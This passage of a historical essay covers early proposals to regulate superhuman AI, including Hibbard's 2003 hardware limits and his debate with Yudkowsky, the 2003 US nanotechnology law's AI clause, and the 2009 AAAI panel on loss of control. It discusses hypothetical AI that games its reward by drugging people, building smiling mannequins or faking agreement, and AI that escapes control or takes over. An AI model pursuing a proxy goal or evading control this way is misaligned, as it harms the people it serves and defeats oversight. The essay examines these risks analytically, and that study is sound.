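The lower limit would have affected gamers within about three years, and the higher one within five, when a $199 graphics card reached it. By 2018, selling an iPhone without an inspection regime would have been illegal. By 2022, a single chip could reach N, which Hibbard had meant as the threshold for an entire superhuman machine.

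These figures make the newer chips look better than they should, because they count different kinds of arithmetic. The phone and the data-centre chips reach their top speeds with short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for neural networks. An H100 is about fifteen times slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, so it would have fallen well below N if regulators had counted 64-bit operations instead. An enforceable law would have had to define a mathematical operation, which Hibbard did not do.

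N itself would have affected nobody for the first few years. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to appear first in facilities like one he linked to, which ran at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. That was 4 per cent of N, and the same as the rated speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world. No computer reached N until Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, did in 2008.

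The chip limit would have interfered with AI research much earlier than N. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto started the boom in neural networks by training one to recognize photographs. They used two gaming cards, each rated at about 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. Their machine ran at about a three-hundredth of N, so the plan would have allowed it to have any goal. But each card exceeded the higher chip limit, so the ban on open sales would have required the researchers to work at a certified centre.

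Hibbard listed several "wild cards" that could upset the plan. In one, Saddam Hussein buys a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hires brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote part of Kazakhstan. A PlayStation 2 performed about 6 billion operations a second, a sixteenth of the lower limit, so it would not have contained the mechanism that stops uncertified clusters. A million of them would have reached six times N. They would also have drawn tens of megawatts of electricity, which might have led to their detection.

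Another uncertainty was whether a program could achieve human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations a second. Such a program could run on one unrestricted chip. A limit on hardware works only if dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, and nobody in 2003 knew whether it did.

### A speed or a total?

Hibbard's plan would have regulated how fast a machine could calculate. Later rules are mostly based on the total amount of calculation used to train a system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The two numbers look similar but measure different things, as speed and distance do.

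They can be compared by multiplying Hibbard's speed by time. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a machine running at exactly N performs about 3.16 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a year. It would take about 317 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Finishing in 100 days would require a speed of nearly 1,200 times N.

Hibbard's threshold was therefore much stricter. Anyone training a model large enough to reach the European threshold would have come under his rule long before. His rule would also have covered OpenAI when it trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or ten years of computing at N. But by the 2020s it would have covered even a university group that trained a program on a single H100, so officials would have had a great many exemptions to handle.

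A speed limit does have an advantage, because an inspector can apply it to a building before anyone switches the computers on, whereas a limit on total computation depends on records of what the computers did. The disadvantage of a speed limit is that the law has to define what counts as one machine. If a company links two data centres in different states, for example, they could count as one artifact or two.

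### Outlaws, foreigners and Congress

Hibbard had already answered a long list of objections on 26 May. He divided the options into prohibiting AI, allowing it without rules, and allowing it with rules. He thought prohibition was impossible because people would build outlaw AIs as the technology matured. He also thought AI without rules would almost certainly be unsafe.

Yudkowsky had said that outlaws would ignore bans, and the same objection applies to regulations. Hibbard replied that having to hide their computers, staff and network connections would slow the outlaws down. He imagined that once the public had seen intelligent machines, a legal project to build safe AI could be funded on the scale of the federal budget ($2.3 trillion), defence spending ($0.4 trillion) or worldwide spending on information technology ($3 trillion).

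This is a good answer, and it explains why Hibbard could call prohibition impossible but still propose something almost as strict. Unlike a ban, which has to hold forever, his rules had to hold only until the legal project won the race. The drawback is that his plan needs the government's own AI to be safe, and a crash programme under competitive pressure may not be cautious.

Someone might also use an outlaw AI to release destructive nanomachines. Hibbard accepted this risk and still favored regulation because he put the probability of unsafe AI without it close to 1. He offered no calculation for that figure.

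His plan was weakest on other countries. He called it "a disturbing problem" that some might not regulate AI, but hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing and that democracies would learn to cooperate. He also argued that democracies were richer, so they might build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. The view that democracy would keep spreading was common in 2003, after so many dictatorships had collapsed in the previous fifteen years. But China remained a one-party state and became one of the two leading countries in AI, so the plan would have needed a treaty between rivals.

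Hibbard later put more trust in openness. In *Open Source AI*, he argued that designers of superhuman machines act as agents for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, and that humanity can't supervise its agents unless it can see the designs. He admitted that malicious people could copy an open design, but he expected benign people to outcompete them. He also rejected Joy's comparison with nuclear weapons, because an elite with secret bombs has good reasons not to use them, while an elite with a secret superintelligence would gain by using it. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but publishing the designs would remove one of the obstacles facing outlaws, so stopping them would depend mostly on the chip controls.

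The angriest argument was about regulators' competence. Hibbard said that government employees included many very smart people, such as those who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He argued that regulators would not have to work out each design themselves, because designers would have to prove that it was safe. In an earlier email, he had compared this to nuclear power, where officials regulate designs they did not invent and public doubts about safety had stopped Americans from building new plants.

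Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because nobody yet knew what a safe AI design looked like. He could imagine rules simple enough that someone who didn't understand intelligence could follow them and be safe, but he could not write them. His existing guidelines would help only researchers who understood the subject well enough to have written them.

This objection is stronger against approving a design than against refusing approval. If designers have to prove safety and nobody knows how, the regulator can refuse, which requires much less expertise. But this also turns Hibbard's licensing scheme into a halt until somebody finds a proof.

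Yudkowsky also distrusted the people who would make the rules. He wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Another list member complained that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. List members had expressed similar hostility when discussing testimony to a hearing attended by Congressman Brad Sherman. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute.

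Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? Voters can replace Congress, whatever its faults. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a small, careful group should build the machine first, so the honest answer to the first question was fairly close to yes.

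Hibbard later became more worried about how laws get written. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he noted that the main American banking law of 1933 was 37 pages long and the 2010 equivalent was 848, partly because lawyers for the regulated companies had helped to draft it. He expected large numbers of lawyers, this time with help from AI, to do the same to AI regulation, in which case his one-sentence rule of 2003 would not have lasted long.

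### Hard or soft takeoff

Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI project called Novamente, wrote in a 23 May message, which Hibbard quoted, that the dispute mostly came down to whether people expected a hard or a soft takeoff. Hibbard's safeguards suited a soft takeoff, whereas the Singularity Institute was planning for a hard one. Goertzel expected something "semi-hard" and did not find that reassuring.

Hibbard accepted this account of his views. He thought intelligent machines were probably decades away, and that the singularity would come years or decades after the first of them. Existing research was making no progress on what he called the grounding problem. He argued that a program can't reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of one. Even with this problem solved, a machine would need long experience to learn good judgment,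 as people do. He also doubted that anyone could keep the first intelligent machines secret for long in a country with many whistle-blowers.

His point about horses has held up poorly, since language models trained only on text later learned to discuss them sensibly. But his forecast of gradual progress has held up better than a forecast of sudden transformation by one small team would have. AI systems improved in public view for years before anyone called them superhuman at much beyond games.

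Gradual improvement in AI helps regulators only if it lasts longer than lawmaking does. Hibbard wanted something like the IAEA, which opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency much of its inspection work, came into force in 1970, 25 years after the bombs. If governments wait for the first intelligent machine before they start, and then move at this pace, a five-year takeoff will end before inspections begin.

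Yet Hibbard didn't want to start early. He wrote that regulation would be "counter-productive" at that stage, when there were lots of experiments but nothing close to real intelligence. He also thought there would be no political pressure for it until machines surprised people with their intelligence, and he was probably right about that. But his own draft, written three days later, weakens his case that early regulation would do harm. A rule that began at 25 times the speed of the world's fastest computer would not have affected any AI experiment in 2003. Congress could have passed it at once and spent the following years training inspectors. Only the chip controls would have been disruptive, and he could have postponed those.

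Yudkowsky had less reason to care about any of this because he was worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI rapidly improves itself. But he conceded that he might leave AIs that couldn't do this to ordinary politics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether a hard takeoff would happen, and neither had much evidence for his forecast.

### Is human happiness a safe goal?

Yudkowsky and Hibbard would still have disagreed about happiness even if they had agreed about everything else. Their dispute went back at least to December 2002, when Yudkowsky argued that a machine run on rewards would delete its own reward system as soon as it could modify itself. He reasoned that the system's only effect would be to change the machine's current goals, and that any change would look harmful when judged by those goals. Hibbard replied that a well-built learner would also have a model of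 the world, which it would use to plan for the long term.

Yudkowsky objected to the draft regulation's target. In a passage quoted by Hibbard, he pointed out that a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices could satisfy the rule by drugging everyone, or do even better by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that displayed the right expressions. The machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to do this. He added that he would prohibit Hibbard's design if he were passing regulations. Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

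Hibbard's main defence was that an intelligent machine would look ahead and learn that long-term happiness comes from family, health, freedom and worthwhile work, and that drugs don't provide it. He had given the same reply when another list member, Durant Schoon, raised the danger of machines that flood the brain with pleasant chemicals. In a later exchange, Hibbard (2006) cited psychologists' distinction between pleasure and a deeper kind of well-being.

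This deals with heroin, but not with a drug that works permanently or with the mannequins. If the reward depends on expressions, a machine that looks further ahead has more reason to build mannequins, because a mannequin can smile for a million years.

The two men returned to the subject in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk. In it, he singled out Hibbard's 2001 column and asked whether a superintelligence built on this plan would cover the galaxy in tiny pictures of smiling faces. He illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and it did very well, but they later discovered that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognize the weather. The story may not be true, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note to *Friendly Artificial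 Intelligence* (2012), but engineers do run into failures of this kind.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the galaxy of smiley faces a contradiction because it required a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a person. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would not be stupid. Its programmers would have given it a test for happiness that worked on every example they had thought to include, but they would not have included a molecular smiley face. The machine might know what they had meant and still pursue what their test rewarded.

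Yudkowsky was right about this, because knowing what somebody intended is different from wanting it. People know that diet cola contains no sugar, and that evolution gave them a taste for sweetness because sugar provides energy, but they drink it anyway. Hibbard's reply shows that the machine could recognize the difference between a person and a picture, but not that it would care about the difference.

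By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper, which he quoted in his complaint about the chapter, he replaced the fixed test for happiness with two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. The other would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness that the first recognized. (Companies later trained chatbots in a loosely similar way, with one network learning to predict which answers people prefer and another learning to produce them.) Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine that could manufacture smiles could also manufacture agreement, for instance with tiny loudspeakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

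Hibbard then withdrew the 2001 proposal that the test should be hard-wired, but kept long-term human happiness as the goal. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version. In this version, the machine would recognize emotions at least as accurately as any human and keep relearning how to do it. It would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill miserable people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the size of the population. It would give extra weight to unhappiness, so that it helped those who needed it most. It would also model what made each person happy in the long term and how people affected one another.

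Each of these conditions blocks a particular disaster, but the list covers only the disasters Hibbard thought of. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) identified one he had missed. A machine that wants people to be satisfied with their lives could alter them so that they were easier to satisfy. None of his 2006 conditions prevents this, and the requirement to keep relearning what people are like might even make it easier, since the machine would still count the altered people as people. Hibbard still thought the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but he said his admission had made it moot. He published a revised design in another paper that year.

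Hibbard wanted AI to have a goal that an inspector could measure, because he expected powerful companies to exploit a vague one. Yudkowsky thought any goal simple enough to measure would differ from what people really wanted, and that a superintelligence would find the difference. Both arguments are good, and if both are right, a law that prescribes an AI's goal will either be vague enough for companies to evade or require a goal that is dangerous for a superintelligence to pursue.

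The history of the happiness clause also supports Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that official backing would freeze a theory of safe AI before it was ready. If Congress had enacted the draft in 2003, the law would have required every powerful learning machine to pursue a goal that its author began revising a year later. But most of the draft does not depend on that clause. Regulators could have kept the threshold, the chip controls, the licences and the inspectors, and asked designers to meet a different safety standard. Until anyone had a standard worth enforcing, regulators could have used the same powers to refuse permission.

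## What did governments do with the warnings?

Hibbard expected politicians to take no interest in intelligent machines until one of them surprised people. But seven weeks before he wrote his draft, a committee of the US House of Representatives had discussed machines more intelligent than any human at a meeting on nanotechnology. Joy's *Wired* article had treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together, and only nanotechnology had a bill before Congress. Superhuman AI therefore entered American law through a nanotechnology programme that had no authority over most AI research.

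In February 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Science, and Mike Honda, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to give federal work on nanotechnology a permanent basis in law. Ten federal agencies already worked together on nanotechnology. Their combined budget request had grown from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004, according to the committee's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

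### The hearing of April 2003

The committee held its hearing on 9 April. The staff briefing, printed with the transcript in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), summarized Joy's article and Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a 2002 novel about swarms of intelligent microscopic robots. The staff noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but credited him with energizing a debate. Four people testified:

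- Ray Kurzweil
- Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a centre at Rice University on nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment
- Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute
- Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute

Joy was not among them. Legislators heard the case against relinquishment from its best-known critic, and nobody made the case for it.

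Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, repeated his objections to relinquishment. He recommended spending 3 to 5 per cent of the budget on ethical, legal and social research, as the Human Genome Project had done. He also wanted much more money for defences against engineered viruses, and quicker approval for them, because drug makers, unlike terrorists, must satisfy a regulator. He thought existing rules were enough for products likely to appear soon. He repeated his forecast of computers more powerful than the brain but made no recommendation about AI.

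Kurzweil again cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, and added that the software industry had managed this without regulation or licensing of programmers. Winner objected that a computer virus stays inside computers, whereas nanotechnology's products could enter people's bodies and the biosphere. He wanted researchers to test them on a small scale first, so that any harm would be reversible. Winner's objection is weaker for AI, which is itself software, but Kurzweil's example is weaker too, because a computer virus doesn't study the antivirus company and change its plans, as an advanced AI might.

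Winner (2003) wrote afterwards that he was the only witness to question the basic case for funding nanotechnology ahead of other national needs. He mainly proposed that panels of ordinary citizens help assess the technology. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had few other ways to get such advice. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, feared that the panels would give a platform to "nuts" and put sociology majors in charge of engineers.

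Most of the members who spoke favoured research on ethics. Several did so because they did not want consumers to turn against nanotechnology as Europeans had turned against genetically modified food. Nick Smith of Michigan wrote that the research would help to limit the influence of groups that called nanotechnology too dangerous to pursue. Legislators who pay for research to reassure the public are unlikely to welcome a finding that some line of work should stop. Winner warned that he had more than once seen ethicists grow so close to the scientists they worked with that they raised only trivial questions.

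### Sherman's question

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, brought up machine intelligence. He told the witnesses that nanotechnology might produce new orders of intelligence, through genetic engineering, non-organic machines or some combination. He imagined Neanderthals asking "Is that us?" when they met the first Cro-Magnons. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", more so than nuclear fusion, because fusion was a product of intelligence. He said that less than a decade after Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions, it had become necessary to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

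Sherman answered people who thought it foolish to control science by pointing to the war in Iraq, then in its third week. He said the government's case for the war was that the wrong people were doing the wrong kinds of science. His example soon looked weaker, because investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons the government had described. The war suggests that a country using force to enforce a ban on AI, as Bostrom had proposed for nanotechnology, might attack somebody who had not broken it.

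Sherman asked each witness how long it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence surpassing any known human's. Kurzweil said 26 years (2029), Colvin 45 (2048), and Peterson 25 to 30 (2028 to 2033). Winner said he hoped it would never happen. He thought the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn that research was heading towards a successor species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil replied that the result would be an enhanced human species, citing people with Parkinson's disease who already had computers in their brains.

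These dates are poor evidence about AI. Sherman had told the witnesses to shout out a number, and joked that everyone would forget it within ten years. Colvin later called technology forecasting a dangerous game and said the prospect was too distant to study with much accuracy. Even so, three of the four experts had just told a congressional committee to expect superhuman intelligence within 45 years, and the next member to ask questions asked about genetically modified crops.

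Near the end of the discussion, David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, said that the nuclear test ban treaty is a ban on experiments, which many nations had accepted. He gave the church's treatment of Galileo as an example of a ban that nobody would now defend. No one in the discussion came closer to asking whether some research should be off limits, and Wu did not apply the comparison to AI.

### What Congress accepted and what it refused

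The committee met on 1 May to amend the bill. Its report lists the amendments, and the table compares the ones on societal concerns with the law Congress passed.

| Amendment | Proposed by | Committee's decision | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the implications of "non-human intelligence" | Sherman | Adopted | Reworded to cover AI "which exceeds human capacity" |
| Commission a study of whether safe nanotechnology needs standards, including for its use in AI | Sherman | Adopted | Kept, with an earlier deadline |
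| Require research centres to address societal and ethical concerns | Chris Bell | Adopted | Kept |
| Convene citizens' panels | Eddie Bernice Johnson | Rejected | Included as one possible method of consulting the public |
| Reserve at least 5 per cent of the money for research on societal and ethical implications | Sherman and Bell | Rejected | Left out |

The committee was willing to write Sherman's concerns into the bill, but not to reserve money for them. Five per cent would have been about $36 million in the first year. The committee had good reason to think that this research would not happen without reserved funds. Boehlert himself had told the hearing that in 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, invited proposals on nanotechnology's effects on society, received few and funded none. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the competition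 and blamed the way the foundation had organized it. Studies of society were one of six optional extras for applicants, and the panels judging the proposals for new centres included no social scientists.

There was a reasonable argument against reserving the money. If few researchers had applied, $36 million a year might have paid for a lot of weak work. By 2003 the foundation had also begun requiring applicants for some new centres to cover societal implications. A reserved fund would probably have done little for AI anyway, because nanoparticles were already in sunscreen and Colvin could point to gaps in knowledge of their effects on the body.

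Sherman called the vote shortsighted. In *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (The Hill, 2003), he said the technology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear weapons" and that the field's Einsteins owed the public more than six years' notice. He suggested that one of humanity's last important choices might be whether to be succeeded by a genetically engineered organism or a computer. He was unsure about the computer because nobody knew whether engineers could make one self-aware and ambitious, while genetic engineers start with material that already is.

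Wiener's bottle factory does harm without self-awareness, so Sherman was looking for the wrong warning sign. But he kept working on the subject, and in 2008, as chairman of a House subcommittee on nonproliferation, he held a hearing on whether genetic and other technologies for modifying humans needed international regulation.

The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on 7 May, according to the National Institutes of Health's summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The two chambers agreed on a final version in November, and President George W. Bush signed it into law on 3 December as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

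### What the AI clause required

The clause appears in a list of things that the national nanotechnology programme must do. In the text of the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), the programme has to ensure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns while nanotechnology is being developed. These include its potential use "in enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The Act gives the programme four ways of doing this:

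- setting up research to identify such concerns, and publicizing the results
- requiring federally funded nanotechnology centres to include work on them
- combining this research with the technical research as far as possible
- holding regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels

Officials also had to report each year what they spent on these activities. An advisory panel and outside reviewers each had to assess whether the programme was dealing with the concerns adequately.

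All these duties fell on the government. A company building an AI did not have to test it, register it or tell anyone about it. The Congressional Budget Office had already found that the House bill placed no mandates on the private sector. The Act did not specify how much of the research should be about AI, so a centre could comply without studying AI at all. It also did not define "exceeds human capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover a pocket calculator doing arithmetic. It did not specify what should happen if the research found that superhuman AI would be dangerous.

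The wording had also become weaker since May. Under the House bill, officials were to ensure that concerns would be "addressed", but under the Act the concerns only have to be "considered". The bill mentioned the possible development of nonhuman intelligence in general, while the Act mentions only the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. If a programmer had written a superintelligence for an ordinary computer in 2004, as Yudkowsky hoped to do, the clause might not have covered it.

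Under a broad definition of nanotechnology, though, the clause covered a great deal. Kurzweil had told the committee that many people now counted anything with key features smaller than about 100 nanometres as nanotechnology, and that computer chips already had features that small. The chips that trained the large AI systems of the 2020s had much smaller features. An energetic official could have used the clause to fund research on what such chips might make possible, ten or fifteen years before that research became urgent.

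Both passages on AI in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* were still in force in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT.

### What the reviewers and researchers did

The second passage on AI required the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The Act named six topics, the last of which was the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The Council's *Statement of Task* for its review committee repeats all six, so the reviewers knew that Congress had asked about AI.

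Their report, *A Matter of Size*, came out in 2006, about a year after the deadline. Its recommendations on responsible development were mainly about health, safety and the environment, and called for more research on the effects of nanomaterials. It recommended no standards or guidelines for AI. The reviewers did examine another speculative question, whether manufacturers could one day build products molecule by molecule. They concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems could do.

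Blaming the reviewers for this would be unfair. Congress had asked them to evaluate a research programme that cost about a billion dollars a year, cover thirteen topics in the main evaluation, and complete two additional studies. Congress's question about superhuman AI was sensible, but the committee had the wrong expertise to answer it. The reviewers were experts on nanotechnology, and the risks of superhuman AI depend far more on its goals and software than on the size of its transistors.

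Research on nanotechnology in society eventually got some money. In 2005 the National Science Foundation set up two centres for it, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They received about $6 million and $5 million over five years, or a little over $2 million a year in total. The Act authorized about $3.7 billion for 2005 to 2008, so the 5 per cent that Sherman and Bell wanted would have been about $46 million a year. The actual gap was smaller than these figures suggest, because the foundation also made smaller grants and other agencies paid for work on toxicity.

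The researchers at Santa Barbara studied subjects such as the public's perception of risk. Those at Arizona State also studied human enhancement, which addressed the first half of the Act's phrase about intelligence. Neither centre made AI that exceeds human capacity a main subject. Very few academics anywhere studied it in 2005, so a grant programme would probably have struggled to find applicants, though a fund reserved for AI might have drawn some into the field.

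### Rules for ordinary robots

Roboticists and officials in other countries were discussing ethics during the same years, for more practical reasons. Factory robots had mostly worked behind fences, but companies now hoped to sell robots that would clean homes and look after old people. Somebody had to decide how safe these robots should be and who was responsible when one hurt a customer.

In January 2004, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio brought engineers together with philosophers, lawyers and theologians at a symposium in Sanremo to discuss the ethics of designing and using robots, which he called "roboethics". The symposium helped start a new academic field but produced no rules.

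A month later, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, issued the World Robot Declaration. They expected the next generation of robots to live alongside people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The rest of the declaration was about creating a market for robots, for instance by setting technical standards and encouraging public bodies to buy them. It included no guidance on what to do if robots did not meet these expectations.

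The European roadmap of 2006 was much more thorough. Veruggio edited it for EURON, a network of robotics researchers funded by the European Commission, after a workshop in Genoa. The roadmap covered robotics one application at a time, from factory machines and domestic servants to surgery, toys and weapons, and listed the benefits and problems of each. Veruggio and his colleagues considered only what they could foresee within about ten years. They thought it was too early to deal with robots that might develop consciousness, free will or emotions, and barely mentioned them.

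The roadmap's ten-year limit kept it close to the evidence and worked well for products like robot vacuum cleaners, but it excluded superintelligence, which Moravec and Kurzweil both expected to take decades. If every official body looks only ten years ahead, none will examine a danger until it is ten years away, and they will not know when they have reached that point.

In March 2007 South Korea's commerce ministry announced a Robot Ethics Charter. Its officials expected robots to be common in homes within a decade or so. They had a small team, which included a science fiction writer, draft the charter. It was to cover manufacturers and users, and would deal with people who abused robots or became addicted to them and with robots that harmed people. It would also protect the data that household robots collected.

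Press reports said that the charter's drafters would draw on Asimov's laws. Vinge and Yudkowsky had both argued years earlier that such laws would not restrain a superhuman machine, but the charter was for household robots. The laws were little use for those robots either, because no robot in 2007 could tell whether its actions would harm somebody. The team produced a draft, but the government did not formally adopt it at the time.

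The British principles took the opposite approach to Asimov's. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's academic engineering, held a meeting with the country's arts and humanities council. The experts there wrote five principles for the people who design, build and use robots, and the council published them the next year:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
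2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Nobody should design a robot to deceive vulnerable users, and it should be obvious that it is a machine.
5. It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

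None of the five efforts dealt with superintelligence, and only the European roadmap gave a reason for leaving such questions out. The British principles were the clearest of the five and the most useful for ordinary robots, though they had no legal force and allowed an exception for the military. They assume that a robot is a tool under somebody's control. The fifth principle would help a family find the person to sue if a care robot dropped a patient, but it would be little help with a machine that its owner could no longer switch off.

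## What did the AI profession conclude in 2009?

In 2008 Eric Horvitz convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz was a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the profession's main scientific society. He asked the panel to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, a question the roboticists had left out. Most members thought this unlikely. They recommended more research, and some wanted the profession to reassure the public.

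### Who sat on the panel

Horvitz had mixed motives. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said AAAI would eventually have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were taking the place of religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture. But he had also been friendly with Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked". In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Horvitz said people outside the field were now studying Good's essay on the ultraintelligent machine like a Bible. Even if the scenarios were crazy or improbable, he thought it would be useful to learn whether researchers could do anything about them in advance.

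The panel had 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all were prominent AI researchers. Tom Mitchell, for example, had written a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun had led the team whose driverless car won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005. AAAI asked the panel to consider whether research guidelines would be valuable and whether policies should restrict the behaviour of autonomous systems, so the members were free to propose governance.

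The panel's members split into three subgroups and talked by phone and email from mid-2008. In February 2009 they met in private for a weekend at Asilomar, the conference centre in California where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. Six of them described the work at a one-hour public session in Pasadena on 15 July, according to *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a programme page from IJCAI, an international AI conference. In August the two chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

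| Subgroup, as AAAI set it up | Chair | Main results in the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, concerns, control and guidelines | David McAllester | Scepticism about an intelligence explosion and loss of control, a call for research on verifying behaviour, and a plan to reassure the public |
| Nature and timing of disruptive advances | Milind Tambe | Proposals for research on privacy, on cooperation between people and machines, and on malicious use |
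| Ethical and legal challenges | David Waltz | Questions about liability and about machines that appear to have feelings |

By August the chairs had dropped the word "guidelines" from the first subgroup's name, and they called the second subgroup's subject "shorter-term challenges". The interim report contains no guidelines and no dates for disruptive advances.

### What the panel found

The members all agreed that human-level AI is possible in principle, as Campbell reported from the Pasadena session in a *New Scientist* article, *Smart machines* (2009). Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years away. The shortest estimate pointed to 2029, and Kurzweil had told Congress to expect machines more intelligent than people in that same year. So at least one member of a panel generally sceptical of futurists thought Kurzweil's date was possible.

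Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organizations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach outsiders about AI's benefits and direct their attention to problems that researchers could act on sooner.

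The panel did support some research that would be useful if the sceptics were wrong. Members agreed on the value of methods for understanding and verifying what a complex computer system might do, so that it surprised people less often. They also reviewed attempts to turn something like Asimov's laws into formal constraints on a program. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more carefully and to distinguish different kinds, since technical work might show how likely and how dangerous each kind was. This was sensible because not every kind would continue indefinitely. If each generation's gains shrank fast enough, for instance, progress would level off.

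The panel was much more worried about criminals. Campbell described a virus that would infect someone's smartphone, analyze their messages, voice, diary and bank details, and then impersonate them with little help from the thieves who planted it. Most of the researchers thought they could build one themselves, and Mitchell reasoned that organized criminals could too. The chairs also worried about hostile governments. They knew of no such attack, but they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of one appeared.

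Waltz's subgroup considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions in areas such as medical treatment and weapons targeting. It asked whether existing law could assign liability when such a system caused harm that nobody had foreseen, but it did not propose a rule. If a program recommends the wrong drug, for example, the patient might sue the doctor who followed the advice, the hospital that bought the program or the company that wrote it.

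It also discussed machines that express sympathy without feeling any. Horvitz had built one, a program that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. The New York Times reported that a physician had praised the idea to Horvitz and said he had no time for sympathy himself.

Horvitz told the newspaper that one possible control was to do some research in a high-security laboratory, but he and Selman left this out of the interim report. The idea would have needed much more development, because somebody would have to decide which experiments belonged in the laboratory, and it is easier to copy a program out of a building than to remove a microbe from one.

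AAAI seems never to have published a final report. The chairs wrote in August 2009 that they had not yet issued one, and that sentence was unchanged when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a book of essays on the singularity. In 2026 AAAI still offered only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena. The profession's judgement on whether AI could escape human control therefore consists of a few pages in which the two chairs summarized what the others thought.

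### Were the panel's reasons good?

The chairs' main reason was the slow pace of progress in AI. They wrote that AI scientists openly called it "somewhat disappointing", given the hopes of earlier years. They used this to explain why their meeting differed from the biologists' meeting in 1975. The biologists had just learned to modify genetic material, their work was moving quickly, and they had halted some of it while they decided what to do. The chairs wrote that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". They attributed the sense of urgency to people outside the field, and mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it.

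Slow progress is good evidence that a danger is not imminent, and the panel was right that this one was not. But it is weaker evidence about what would happen once progress sped up, and it is no evidence about whether a superintelligence could be controlled. A field can also move slowly for decades because it lacks one thing it needs, then move quickly once it has it. Moravec had argued that AI lacked computing power.

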